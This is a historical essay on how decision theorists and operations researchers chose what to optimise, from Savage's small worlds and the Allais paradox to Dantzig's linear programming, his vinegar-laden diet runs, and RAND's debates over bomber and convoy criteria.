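These probabilities can be consistent and still be badly wrong. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, gives the example of a roulette player who can satisfy all of Savage's postulates while betting as though her lucky number were more likely to come up. Savage wanted the theory mainly to check the consistency of his own decisions, and he notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern might not have endorsed that use.

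### Small worlds

Savage's theory treats a whole life as one decision. A person considers every possible state of the world and every possible plan, then chooses one plan once and for all. Her preferences cannot change along the way, because after the first choice there is nothing left to decide. So the theory assumes a stable objective, but Savage called the idea of applying it literally "utterly ridiculous". He thought nobody could even plan a picnic or play a game of chess this way.

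Savage proposed applying the theory only in a *small world*, a simplified problem that the person can survey completely. He had no general rule for choosing a small world and thought the choice might be a matter of judgement and experience. He also assumed that thinking takes no time or effort. He wrote that it would be more realistic to treat deliberation as one more act to choose, but he suspected that this would lead to an endless regress.

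Consequences in a small world are never quite final. Savage imagines a man called Jones deciding whether to buy a sedan or a convertible. The value of owning the convertible, which looks like a definite result, still depends on whether Jones gets his holiday somewhere warm, and illness in the family might make him wish he had kept the money.

Savage found that this can distort probabilities. Suppose Jones thinks a sunny summer and a wet one equally likely, and a convertible would be worth 3 units to him in a sunny summer and 1 in a wet one. If he bets with a convertible as the prize, an analyst who assumes that the prize is always worth the same will infer that his probability of sun is

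(0.5 × 3) / (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.75

instead of 0.5. Jones's bets may satisfy all the postulates within the small world, so checking them for consistency will not reveal the mistake. Savage thought people were unlikely to be misled in practice, but he could not find a workable test and called this "ground for caution".

Binmore argues that many later economists dropped the restriction to small worlds and treated Savage's theory as the rational way to make every decision. In his reading, the theory works only after a person has compared her judgements about all the evidence that might arrive and revised them until they are consistent. She cannot do this in a large world, because she does not know what might happen. An unexpected event may give her good reason to rethink her probabilities from the beginning.

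### Allais's choices

In May 1952 Savage presented his theory at a conference in Paris. Over lunch, the French economist Maurice Allais asked him to make two choices, according to Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*. In the version that Allais published in 1953, the first choice is between these gambles:

- A: 100 million francs for certain.
- B: 500 million francs with probability 0.10, 100 million with probability 0.89, and nothing with probability 0.01.

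The second choice is between these:

- C: 100 million francs with probability 0.11, and otherwise nothing.
- D: 500 million francs with probability 0.10, and otherwise nothing.

Many people choose A and D, as Savage did. They would rather have a fortune for certain than accept even a small risk of getting nothing. But when they will probably get nothing anyway, a prize five times as large seems worth a one-percentage-point lower chance of winning.

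No utility function fits both answers. Choosing A over B means that

*u*(100) > 0.10*u*(500) + 0.89*u*(100) + 0.01*u*(0)

and subtracting 0.89*u*(100) from both sides gives

0.11*u*(100) > 0.10*u*(500) + 0.01*u*(0)

Choosing D over C means that

0.10*u*(500) + 0.90*u*(0) > 0.11*u*(100) + 0.89*u*(0)

and subtracting 0.89*u*(0) from both sides gives

0.10*u*(500) + 0.01*u*(0) > 0.11*u*(100)

which contradicts the previous result, whatever utilities the person assigns to the three prizes.

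Savage replied by rewriting the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets. The prizes here are in millions of francs.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

If the winning ticket is between 12 and 100, the choice between A and B makes no difference, and neither does the choice between C and D, so he looked only at tickets 1 to 11, where A is identical to C and B to D. He preferred the certain prize to a 10-to-1 chance of the larger one, so he kept A and switched from D to C. He said that he had corrected an error, although his first answers still attracted him. He compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio because the total of $2,228.41 seems hardly any different, but then realises that he would never spend $93.85 on a radio for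 a car he already owned.

Dietrich and colleagues accept that Savage reasoned his way to consistent preferences, but observe that he never explains why his new way of looking at the choices is the right one. He could also have become consistent by keeping D and switching from A to B. Savage allowed that anyone who still prefers A and D after careful thought must abandon or modify the sure-thing principle.

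Describing the outcomes more fully can also rescue the theory. Getting nothing after turning down a certain fortune may be worse than simply getting nothing. If 500 million is worth 1, 100 million 0.8, ordinary nothing 0 and bitterly regretted nothing −2, then A scores 0.8 and B 0.792, while D scores 0.10 and C 0.088. The common choices of A over B and D over C are then consistent with the theory. But an analyst who may redescribe outcomes freely can make almost any behaviour fit. Savage considered a pilot who risks his life on a stunt. If the pilot needs to convince his colleagues of his courage, the stunt serves as advertising, but the explanation is less convincing if he only needs to prove his courage to himself. Savage warned that such strained explanations could make the theory true by definition.

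From the late 1970s, decision theorists usually cited Allais's example as evidence that real people violate the axioms. Mongin argues that Allais meant it as a claim about rational people. If the example only shows how real people behave, their choices may be mistakes, and expected utility can still serve as the standard for correcting them. If Allais was right, some careful people have preferences that no utility function over the prizes can represent, and an adviser who writes one down for them misstates what they want.

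### Whose utility?

These results concern one person, but an organisation or government has to act for many. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could combine individual rankings into a ranking for the whole group. Majority voting can fail to produce one even with three people. Suppose three partners in the bakery rank a fast, a quiet and a cheap route.

| Partner | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
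|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Fast | Quiet | Cheap |
| Ben | Quiet | Cheap | Fast |
| Cara | Cheap | Fast | Quiet |

In a group of three, two people prefer the fast option to the quiet one, two prefer the quiet one to the cheap one, and two prefer the cheap one to the fast one. The group's majority preferences form a cycle, so no utility function can represent them.

Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. In its now standard form, his theorem shows that when a finite group of at least two people ranks at least three options, no rule for combining their rankings can meet all four of the following conditions. The rule must produce a complete and transitive group ranking whatever complete and transitive rankings the members have. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must prefer it too. The group's ranking of any two options may depend only on how the members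 rank those two, a condition called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. No member may be a dictator whose strict preferences always become the group's.

A points system avoids circles but violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose five partners each give 2 points to their favourite route, 1 to the next and 0 to the last. Three rank them fast, quiet, cheap, and two rank them quiet, cheap, fast. Quiet beats fast by 7 points to 6. If those two partners then move the cheap route to the bottom of their lists, fast beats quiet by 8 to 7, although nobody has changed which of those two routes they prefer.

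Arrow's conditions use only the order in which people rank the options. John Harsanyi, an economist then at the University of Queensland, used their utilities for gambles as well. His 1955 theorem assumes that each person's preferences satisfy the expected utility axioms, that the preferences of an observer judging for the whole society satisfy them too, and that everyone uses the same probabilities. It also assumes that the observer is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. The observer's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities,

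*W* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ

plus a constant that affects no choice. The weights can all be positive if the observer also prefers any lottery that someone prefers and nobody opposes. The sum is linear because *W* depends only on the members' utilities, and both it and they are averages over the possible outcomes.

It is less obvious that the observer should obey the axioms. Suppose Ann and Ben both want the same day off, and giving it to either would add the same amount to the sum. The observer must then be indifferent between giving it to Ann and tossing a coin, but many people would think the coin fairer. Utilities measured using gambles also reflect people's attitudes to risk, so their sum may not be the group's total well-being.

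Harsanyi's theorem also leaves open how much weight to give each person's utility. Suppose one plan gives Ann a utility of 1 and Ben 0.2, and another gives Ann 0.5 and Ben 0.6. With equal weights, the first plan has the higher total, 1.2 to 1.1. But Ben's scale is arbitrary, and if he doubles all his numbers, the second plan has the higher total, 1.7 to 1.4. Ben would make the same choices on either scale, so his choices cannot show which one to use. Someone has to judge how much Ben's gains matter compared with Ann's, and Harsanyi expected people with different values to end up with different social welfare functions.

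## 1947 to 1953: linear programming and the explicit objective function

George Dantzig, a mathematician who had spent the war at the Pentagon, came to the question of what to maximise while working on logistics. In 1946 his colleagues there challenged him to mechanise military planning. The US Air Force needed schedules for deploying units, training crews and delivering supplies, and planners still worked these out by hand.

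In *Linear Programming*, Dantzig recalls that his first model had no objective function. It described how much of each item an activity used or produced, and a plan had to stay within the available resources. A great many plans met this requirement, so planners chose among them by following "ground rules" issued by people in authority. In *Profile of George Dantzig*, Dantzig gave Irv Lustig a typical example: "Go ask General Arnold which alternative he prefers." Henry Arnold had commanded the Army Air Forces during World War II. A big plan might contain hundreds of such subjective rules.

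Planners therefore had to keep running to the general and his assistants with questions, which was no use to someone trying to mechanise the work. By mid-1947 Dantzig had decided to discard the rules and put a single *linear form* in their place. This is a sum such as

*c*₁*x*₁ + *c*₂*x*₂ + … + *c*ₙ*x*ₙ

where each *x* is the amount of one activity and each *c* is a fixed cost per unit. The best plan was now the one that made the sum as small as possible.

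Dantzig thought that planners had not stated explicit goals before because they could not have computed the best way to reach them. His example was assigning 70 men to 70 jobs, where each pairing has a known value. There are 70 × 69 × … × 1 possible assignments, which is more than 10¹⁰⁰. A computer that had checked a billion of them every second since the big bang would have covered only a tiny fraction. Writing down "maximise the total value" would not have helped a planner produce a plan, but a rule about whom to ask did at least produce one.

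The timing fits this explanation only loosely, because Dantzig wrote down his objective before he had any method for minimising it. But his group had learned in late 1946 that electronic computers were coming.

Dantzig also overstated how new the idea was. He told Lustig that nobody knew of objective functions before linear programming, but Arrow (2008), in *George Dantzig in the development of economic analysis*, points out that economists had assumed since about 1870 that firms and consumers optimise. Cottle (2024), in *George B. Dantzig*, a memoir by Dantzig's former student, says it would be a mistake to credit Dantzig with the concept. Dantzig did bring it into military planning.

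Dantzig's second argument for an explicit objective was that people confuse ground rules with goals. He writes that a commander who is asked for the goal will say it is to win the war. Pressed for details, a Navy man might say that the way to win is to build battleships, while an Air Force general might say bombers. But an objective function can contain the same confusion. The example Dantzig gave Lustig was a plan that maximises the number of sorties flown, and sorties are also only a means of winning. One advantage of the ground rules was that General Arnold could take account of things nobody had written down. Dantzig compared the ground rules with later expert systems in AI, which also relied on collections of ad hoc rules.

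Leonid Kantorovich, a mathematician at Leningrad State University, had formulated the same kind of problem eight years earlier. Cottle, Johnson and Wets write in *George B. Dantzig (1914–2005)* that engineers from the Veneer Trust consulted him about using their machines efficiently, which led to a 68-page booklet in 1939. Arrow writes that Kantorovich proved the main theorems but had no general method for solving the problems, and could solve only very small ones by trial and error. So at least one person did state an objective that he could not optimise at scale. The Soviet economy ran on numerical plan targets, but the authorities stopped his work because it resembled "bourgeois" economics. He could not publish a full account until 1959, and Dantzig knew nothing of it in 1947.

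### Two foods, four corners

Suppose someone lives on beans and milk and wants to use linear programming to find the cheapest diet that meets three daily nutrient requirements. The figures in this example are invented, and the nutrients are in arbitrary units.

| | One portion of beans | One portion of milk | Daily requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Protein | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Calcium | 1 | 3 | 9 |
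| Price in cents | 20 | 30 | |

With *x* portions of beans and *y* of milk, the problem is to minimise 20*x* + 30*y* subject to

*x* + *y* ≥ 5, 3*x* + *y* ≥ 9, *x* + 3*y* ≥ 9, *x* ≥ 0, *y* ≥ 0

On a graph, each requirement is a straight line, and the permitted diets lie on or above all three lines. The edge of this region has four corners.

| Beans | Milk | Cost in cents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 270 |
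| 2 | 3 | 130 |
| 3 | 2 | 120 |
| 9 | 0 | 180 |

Dantzig's *simplex method* moves from one corner to a neighbouring one as long as the cost falls. Starting from nine portions of milk, it first follows the protein line, where each portion of beans replaces three of milk and saves 70 cents. It leaves that line at two portions of beans and three of milk, because going further would leave the diet short of energy. It then follows the energy line, where each portion of beans replaces one of milk and saves 10 cents, until it reaches the calcium limit at three portions of beans and two of milk. Replacing another portion of milk would take three more of beans and add 30 cents, so the method stops there, at a cost of 120 cents.

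The method can ignore every diet between the corners. The saving per portion is constant along each edge, so if one step saves money, the next one does too, until another requirement prevents going further. If the steps don't change the cost, the corners at both ends are as good as the points between them. The permitted region also has no dents, so if no neighbouring corner is cheaper than the current one, no permitted diet is cheaper.

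Larger problems have far too many corners to list. In *Origins of the Simplex Method* (1987), Dantzig writes that he first rejected travelling around the outside edges because it seemed sure to be inefficient. He changed his mind when a different geometric view of the problem suggested that the number of steps would be close to the number of constraints. Cottle and colleagues report a rule of thumb of about one and a half steps per constraint. Mathematicians later constructed problems on which the classical simplex method takes exponentially many steps, but it rarely takes that many on practical problems.

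The solution also attaches a value to each constraint. If the energy requirement rises from 5 to 6, the cheapest diet becomes 4.5 portions of beans and 1.5 of milk, which costs 135 cents. The extra unit of energy costs 15 cents, and this is its *shadow price*. The same calculation gives 5 cents for calcium. Protein has a shadow price of zero, because the best diet already contains 11 units and the requirement is only 9. Multiplying each requirement by its shadow price gives

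5 × 15 + 9 × 0 + 9 × 5 = 120

which is the cost of the diet. This equality holds for every linear program that has an optimal solution.

Dantzig learned of this theory, called duality, from John von Neumann in October 1947. Von Neumann guessed that linear programming was mathematically equivalent to game theory, the subject of his 1944 book with Morgenstern. Economists already had a version of the idea. Arrow notes that they had long understood, at first informally, that something in surplus, such as air, has a price of zero. The economist Tjalling Koopmans, who had worked on a similar shipping problem during the war, organised a conference on linear programming in Chicago in 1949. Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, contributed to it, so he knew the subject almost from its beginning.

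Shadow prices help a planner decide which constraints to question. In the example, anyone who doubts the nutritional standards should look at energy before calcium, because cutting the energy requirement by half a unit saves 7.5 cents, while the same cut in calcium saves 2.5 cents. A shadow price holds only over a limited range. Cutting the energy requirement further would save nothing, because protein would then be the limit. Shadow prices also measure everything by its effect on the objective, and taste has no shadow price because it is not part of the problem.

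### The cheapest diet in America

The first large test of the simplex method was a bigger version of the same problem. In 1945 the economist George Stigler had published an estimate of the lowest cost of an adequate diet, using 77 foods and nine nutritional requirements. Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) quotes Stigler's remark that "there does not appear to be any direct method" of finding the minimum. He therefore shortened the list by hand, removing any food that was worse in every respect than some combination of the others. He then tried some of the remaining combinations and arrived at $39.93 a year in 1939 prices.

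The daily diet was about a pound of wheat flour and three-quarters of a pound of dried navy beans, with evaporated milk, cabbage and spinach. Professional dieticians had published low-cost diets that were two or three times as expensive. Stigler explained that the dieticians had allowed for palatability, variety and the prestige of certain foods. He wrote of his own results that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone".

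Stigler still thought the calculation useful, because it separated the cost of nutrition from the cost of everything else people want from food. If an adequate diet costs $40 and a dietician's costs $100, the other $60 pays for taste, variety and custom. An incomplete objective can serve well as a benchmark like this, provided that nobody has to live on the resulting diet. At least one government home economist disliked the comparison. In *The Diet Problem* (1990), Dantzig recalls asking her for data on nutrients. She was friendly until she understood what he wanted, then told him to read Stigler and sent him away. Dantzig later found a footnote in which Stigler mocked "tax supported bureaucrats" for recommending diets that cost twice as much as his own.

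In the autumn of 1947 Jack Laderman of the National Bureau of Standards tested the simplex method on Stigler's data. The problem had 9 equations and 77 unknowns. Laderman divided the columns among nine clerks with desk calculators, who took about 120 man-days to find the optimal diet. It cost $39.69, only 24 cents less than Stigler's. By 1953 an IBM 701 computer could solve and print the problem in 12 minutes.

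Both answers used only a handful of foods, and geometry explains why an optimal diet has so little variety. With nine requirements, a corner of the feasible region combines at most nine foods and leaves the other 68 or more at zero. The simplex method checks only corners, so it never evaluates a diet of 20 foods, even one that costs only a few cents more. According to Conversable Economist, Stigler noted that a slightly larger budget would buy much more variety.

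In the two-food example, a small price change can move the optimum to an extreme. If milk costs 59 cents a portion, the cheapest diet is still three portions of beans and two of milk, for 178 cents. At 61 cents, that diet would cost 182 cents, and the optimum changes to nine portions of beans and no milk, for 180. Most people would pay the extra two cents to avoid eating nine portions of beans, but the objective doesn't include that preference. Unless a constraint prevents it, minimising an objective will sacrifice any amount of something the objective omits for even the smallest saving. The omitted thing may not end up at its worst possible level, but only by luck.

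*Updated Study Shows Baseline Annual Diet Costs Less for Women Than Men* (2000), from INFORMS, the American professional society for OR, reports a new calculation with 1998 prices. The results were no more appetising than before. The optimal daily diet for a man included more than seven tablespoons of lard, a hundredth of an ounce of beef liver and about a twelfth of an orange. INFORMS says the method is unsuitable for diets that people would follow literally but has proved valuable for mixing chicken and cattle feed. Stigler's objective, to meet nutritional requirements at the lowest cost, is much closer to that of a farmer buying feed than to that of a person choosing meals.

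### Maximising the feeling of fullness

In the early 1950s Dantzig moved to the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that worked mainly for the Air Force. His doctor told him to lose weight, and he decided to follow whatever diet a linear program produced. His colleague Ray Fulkerson thought this was crazy and said that they solved models for other people to follow, not for themselves.

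Dantzig needed a new objective because he was not interested in saving money. He thought the trouble with diets was hunger, and he wanted to maximise "the feeling of feeling full" on fewer than 1,500 calories a day. No table listed how full each food made people feel, so he used the weight of the food minus the weight of its water as a proxy. He had data for more than 500 foods punched onto cards and ran the problem on RAND's IBM 701.

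The first answer was a plausible list of foods plus 500 gallons of vinegar. The data listed vinegar as a weak acid containing no water, so every gallon counted as solid food. Dantzig decided that vinegar was not a food and removed it. The next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He tried four in a cup of hot water and had to spit the mixture out. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements included no limit on salt, the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig set a limit of three cubes.

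The next day's diet called for two pounds of bran. His wife, Anne, doubted that he would even reach the hospital after eating that much, so they limited the bran as well. The following menu was almost the same, but with two pounds of blackstrap molasses instead of the bran. Anne, who had found some good ideas in the computer's menus, then put him on a diet of her own, and he lost 22 pounds.

Dantzig gave different figures in his interview with Lustig, where the diet included a couple of gallons of vinegar and the limit on bouillon was two cubes. The smaller amount of vinegar is easier to believe, because 500 gallons would fit within 1,500 calories only if the data listed vinegar at three calories a gallon or less. The sequence of absurd answers and patches is the same in both accounts.

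A simplified version of the problem shows why one absurd food followed another. If the calorie limit were the only constraint, the best plan would get every calorie from the food with the most recorded dry weight per calorie. Removing that food would shift all the calories to the food ranked second, and capping the second would shift the remainder to the third. The real problem also had nutritional requirements, but the same thing happened. Each fix removed or capped one food and left the objective unchanged, so the next run selected another food that scored well for similar reasons. Charles Hitch, an economist at RAND, later warned analysts against repairing a bad criterion with constraints.

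Only the vinegar came from wrong data. The bouillon and bran came from missing limits, which were so obvious that nobody had thought to write them down. The doctor's remark about salt makes sense as advice to people, who stop when something tastes unbearable, but the computer had only the numbers on the cards. The objective stayed fixed during each run, but Dantzig was protected because he and Anne could inspect the answer before supper and change the problem overnight. The mistakes would have been harder to spot in a plan for a million people.

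Dantzig traced the use of upper bounds on variables in linear programming to the bouillon cubes. At first these bounds made problems harder to compute, because each one counted as another constraint. Cottle and colleagues write that he later devised a version of the simplex method that handled bounds with only a little extra bookkeeping, after a similar need arose in scheduling jobs on RAND's computer. This made it easier to correct a model by adding bounds, though an analyst still had to notice which ones were missing.

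Part of the problem was the linear form, which gives every unit of an item the same value, so the two-hundredth bouillon cube counts for as much as the first. The statistician Harold Hotelling had objected more generally when Dantzig presented his method in 1948, saying "we all know the world is nonlinear". Von Neumann replied on Dantzig's behalf that people should use the method only where its axioms hold. Dantzig later conceded that Hotelling was right, but added that linear inequalities can approximate most of the nonlinear relations that planners meet.

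The remedy for *The Diet Problem* came in 1979, when *The Cost of Decent Subsistence* made preference for a food depend on how much of it people eat and how often, and used nonlinear programming to maximise total preference within a budget. If each extra portion adds less enjoyment than the one before, the best diet can be a mixture that is not at a corner of the feasible region. This corrects the value placed on foods and quantities, but it does not account for considerations the modeller leaves out, such as salt.

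### More than one interest

The Air Force planning problems that had prompted linear programming proved too large for it. Cottle and colleagues quote a 1951 description of an organisation with over a million people, about a thousand occupational skills and roughly a million kinds of supplies and equipment. Dantzig acknowledged in 1957 that computers would not be powerful enough to prepare detailed Air Force programs, even on the most optimistic forecasts. Industry found uses for the method sooner, with an early success in blending aviation gasoline. An oil company could state its objective in dollars and had managers with the authority to choose it.

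Public planning lacked that advantage, and faster computers could not supply it. In the 1983 version of *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming*, Dantzig says real planning is improvised because it involves many interest groups, each with several objectives. If planners had lacked only a way to calculate, explicit objectives should have spread as calculation became easier, but if they lacked agreement, someone still had to decide whose objective to use.

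If the groups' objectives are added together, the dispute becomes one about their weights, and a small change in the weights can greatly change the solution to a linear program. Suppose dairy farmers persuade the planner in the two-food example to credit each portion of milk with extra value, which is subtracted from its price of 30 cents. With a credit of 23 cents, the best diet is two portions of beans and three of milk. With a credit of 24 cents, it is nine portions of milk and no beans, and the actual cost of the food rises from 130 cents to 270. Each diet is optimal for its weights, and the simplex method cannot be used to decide which credit is right.

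## 1950 to 1965: RAND analysts and the problem of choosing a criterion

Wartime analysts could check their measures against results that came in every month. After the war, the US Air Force wanted advice from the RAND Corporation on bombers that would enter service years later, for a war that might never happen. RAND had to decide what to maximise without any results to check its choice against.

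RAND's most ambitious early project was a study of how to bomb the Soviet Union. Edwin Paxson, who had done operations research for the American bomber force in England, took charge of it in 1947. Watts (2017), in *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments*, traces the study's ambitions to Warren Weaver, who had run a wartime panel on applied mathematics and hoped for a mathematical science of warfare. Weaver thought of "military worth" as something like profit, the largest excess of return over cost. Paxson tried to put every part of an atomic attack into equations, and the work kept growing. Some of the equations were far from reality. In his model of a duel in the air, a well-placed interceptor had a 60 per cent chance of shooting down a bomber, compared with 2 per cent in the war.

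In 1949 RAND's managers pressed Paxson to finish, and he narrowed the problem. He fixed the amount of fissile material and the money available over four years, then looked for the bombs and aircraft that would do the most damage in "an initial bombing strike". His report of March 1950 covered at least 400,000 combinations of bomb and bomber. He ranked them by damage done for a fixed cost, damage per pound of aircraft lost, and damage per aircrew lost. Turboprops, which are propeller aircraft driven by turbines, ranked above faster and more expensive jets on all three criteria.

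All three criteria assumed a single strike and a small budget, so their agreement was less reassuring than it seemed. Staff at the Air University, including General George Kenney, the report's fiercest critic, objected to both assumptions. Paxson gave no value to bombers that survived the first strike, although they could fly again. Suppose the same money buys 100 turboprops or 60 jets, the defenders shoot down 40 per cent of the turboprops and 10 per cent of the jets on each raid, and every bomber that gets through destroys one target. The turboprops destroy 60 targets on the first raid and the jets destroy 54. After a second raid, the jets lead by about 103 targets to 96.

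The budget assumption did not last long either. President Truman had proposed limiting defence spending to $14.3 billion for fiscal year 1950. The Korean War began in June 1950, and the Defense Department's budget for 1951 exceeded $47 billion. The Air Force had already ordered jet bombers and rejected Paxson's advice.

Watts thinks the long career of the B-52, the jet that the Air Force bought instead, largely vindicates that decision. That career is good evidence that the B-52 was adaptable, but it does not show that turboprops would have failed at the one job Paxson gave them. The Air Force also did not find the B-52 by applying a better criterion. Mandeles (1998) writes in *The Development of the B-52 and Jet Propulsion* that the people responsible disagreed about the requirements, kept revising them, and ended up with a different aircraft from the one they had expected. According to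 the book's foreword, this "messy" process prevented an early commitment to the wrong design.

By 1952 RAND's managers had given up on a mathematical science of war. Its economists concluded that the problem was the choice of criterion. In January 1951 six of them wrote *What Is the Best System?*, the earliest statement of the criterion problem that Watts has found. They argued that identifying the best system would take a "Social Utility function", which nobody had or knew how to derive. Analysts had to use something simpler, but a ratio of one physical output to one physical input was usually a poor choice, because getting the most from one scarce input generally means wasting others. In Paxson's results, for example, the best bomber weighed about 107,000 pounds when judged by damage per pound lost, and about 170,000 pounds when judged by damage per crew lost.

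Roland McKean, another RAND economist, later gave an example of how ratios can mislead. One bombing system destroys 10 targets for $1 billion, and another destroys 200 for $50 billion. The first has the better ratio, 10 targets per billion dollars against 4, but it might "merely invite and lose a war inexpensively". Paxson avoided this mistake when he compared damage with cost, because he fixed the budget. Fixing the budget helped less when he compared damage with crews lost, because that ratio can be highest for a force that does little damage and loses almost nobody.

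### Where to put the bombers

In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND where to build overseas bases for Strategic Air Command, the force that would carry out an atomic attack. Congress had set aside $1.5 billion for such bases. Albert Wohlstetter, then a consultant to RAND, nearly turned down the job because it looked like a tedious comparison of sites. He took it after realising that a base within easy reach of Soviet targets was also within easy reach of Soviet bombers.

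Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954), in *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, compared systems of bases by the distances from each base to the targets, to the best points for entering Soviet airspace, to its supplies, and to the places from which the enemy could attack it. They estimated how much striking power each system would have in a war in which the Soviet Union also attacked the bombers. Under the Air Force's original plan, most medium bombers would have moved overseas when war broke out. The team expected most of the force to suffer serious damage on the ground, which left this plan with less destructive power than any alternative.

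Keeping the bombers in the United States and refuelling them in the air would have made them safer but cost too much. Watts reports that extending the B-47 bomber's radius from 1,750 to 3,600 nautical miles by aerial refuelling tripled the cost of the system, and that extending it to 5,200 nautical miles multiplied the cost by ten. Wohlstetter's team recommended that the bombers fly from American bases and land overseas only briefly to refuel.

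The Air Force adopted this policy, and Edward Quade of RAND later credited the study with saving a billion dollars in construction. The study may have had somewhat less influence than its reputation suggests, because Wohlstetter and colleagues themselves wrote that Air Force plans were already moving in the same direction.

Paxson had fixed his objective early so that he could finish the calculation, but Wohlstetter revised his as he learned more and tested it in some 92 briefings to the Air Force. He looked for bases that would work reasonably well in many different wars rather than for a precise optimum. Andrew Marshall, a colleague at RAND, considered Wohlstetter's openness to changing the criterion his "crucial invention".

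### Criteria as stand-ins

Charles Hitch, who headed RAND's economics division, raised the problem with the wider profession in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems* (Hitch, 1953). He complained that analysts usually adopted the "first plausible payoff function which springs to mind", and warned that unless they learned to choose better, their methods might prove "worse than useless" to their new clients in government and industry.

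McKean's *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research* (1953), a lecture based on Hitch's article, treats criteria as proxies. People use a "proximate" indicator because they can rarely calculate how a decision will affect the utility, profit or welfare they want. A machinery company that cannot work out how each method of delivering spare parts would change its profits may instead look for the cheapest way to deliver within 48 hours. That test ignores whether deliveries are reliable and whether the parts arrive undamaged.

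Profit is not a clear objective either. One policy may bring more profit this year and less in five years, and another may have higher expected profits but a greater risk of ruin. To rank them, the managers need a function that weighs early profits against late ones and safe profits against risky ones. McKean thought analysts knew this function no better than they knew an individual's utility function.

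He also told a joke about a motorcycle policeman chasing a speeding driver who had secretly fitted his car with a more powerful engine. The policeman had almost caught up when the car shot ahead. He judged his own speed by the gap between them, so he concluded that his motorcycle had stopped and got off to see what was wrong.

*Sub-optimisation* happens when someone below the top of an organisation makes a decision using a narrower criterion than the organisation's own. It is unavoidable because nobody at the top can decide everything. Suppose a sales department can spend $1,000 to bring in $20,000 of orders, or $5,000 to bring in $60,000. If it maximises sales per dollar spent, it will choose to spend $1,000, because the ratio is 20 instead of 12. But if the goods cost half their price to make, the company earns $9,000 when the department spends $1,000 and would have earned $25,000 if it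 had spent $5,000.

Departments also overlook their effects on one another. If the delivery department has idle trucks, it may treat them as free, although another department could have used them. It may also ignore the advertising that the sides of the trucks could carry. McKean wanted analysts to choose the criterion that top executives would choose if they had time to study the problem themselves.

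One remedy was for departments to charge each other. Soldiers who buy their uniforms from an allowance have a reason to look after them, as the army wants. If they also had to buy their rifles and grenades from it, they might economise in ways the army would not want.

Hitch's *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis* (1955) describes a case from air defence. Certain interceptors carried enough weapons for a 50 per cent chance of destroying a bomber, which experienced officers thought excellent by the standards of the last war. But the aircraft cost so much to buy and operate that even lavish spending on weapons would barely have changed the total. RAND found that more weapons would raise the chance of a kill by nearly half, while the extra weight would reduce the aircraft's performance by only about 5 per cent. By saving on weapons, the Air Force was spending more for each bomber it destroyed.

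Some questions can safely be decided at a lower level. Once the Air Force had decided to keep some bombers in the United States, analysts could compare bigger aircraft with aerial refuelling by asking which destroyed more targets for the money. But the choice between American and overseas bases also affected allies, air defence and foreign policy, so no criterion designed for bombers alone could settle it. Hitch called distinguishing between these two kinds of question "an art".

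### Ships in harbour

In May 1956 the mathematician Bernard Koopman (not the economist Tjalling Koopmans) addressed the Operations Research Society of America on fallacies in the field. Hitch replied in a short comment, *Professor Koopman on Fallacies* (1956), and agreed that the most common fallacies arose in choosing criteria. He blamed a belief that value judgements were "not science", which led analysts to avoid the subject. He wrote that their journals were full of articles on mathematical techniques and case studies in which analysts chose and reported their criteria casually.

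Hitch wrote that, in his experience, results were far more sensitive to the criterion than to the mathematical model, although analysts spent most of their time debating the model. His only example was a study of airport parking, so the claim is an experienced practitioner's judgement, not a measured finding. Paxson's bomber study supports this claim only partly. Changing the criterion changed the best weight for a turboprop, but only a different scenario or budget made the jet the best choice again.

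Koopman had names for two ways of avoiding the choice of a criterion. "Authorititis" meant letting the customer choose it. "Mechanitis" meant using machines as a substitute for thought, for example by optimising every criterion that came to mind. An analyst might then recommend the option that came out best under the most criteria, which Hitch called "misplaced democracy", or hand all the conflicting answers to a customer who understood them even less than the analyst did.

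Letting the customer choose the criterion is not obviously a mistake, since the customer has to live with the result. McKean proposed that the customer describe the general aims and the analyst find a criterion that serves them. But Hitch had conceded in 1955 that decision makers sometimes differ in their ultimate values. In that case, he wrote, the analyst can only say which system suits which aim.

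Hitch's best-known example concerns the warships that form a screen around a convoy. Koopman had suggested judging a screen's defensive value by the probability that it keeps enemy submarines out. Hitch pointed out that the best way to keep submarines from getting through is probably to leave all the ships in harbour. If the analyst rules that out, the next best way is to concentrate the escorts in a few very dense screens, which would allow few convoys to sail.

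Suppose there are 24 escorts, and one submarine attacks each convoy. With all 24 escorts around a single convoy, the submarine has a 5 per cent chance of getting through. With six escorts around each of four convoys, the chance is 20 per cent. If a submarine that gets through sinks a quarter of the ships, the single convoy delivers on average 98.75 per cent of its cargo, while the four convoys together deliver 3.8 convoys' worth. Concentrating the escorts cuts a submarine's chance of getting through to a quarter of what it would be, but also cuts the cargo delivered to about a quarter.

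Hitch drew two rules from the example. The criterion for a low-level problem must be consistent with higher-level aims, in this case getting shipping across the ocean. He also told analysts to beware of any criterion they had to hedge "repeatedly" with constraints to prevent absurd results. George Dantzig had to do this with his diet, adding one limit after another.

The rule is only a warning, and Hitch allowed that keeping submarines out might be a good criterion for "some highly constrained low-level problems". If someone else has already fixed the number of convoys and the escorts for each, an officer who only decides where to station the escorts can do little harm by using this criterion. It becomes dangerous when the analyst may also decide how many ships sail.

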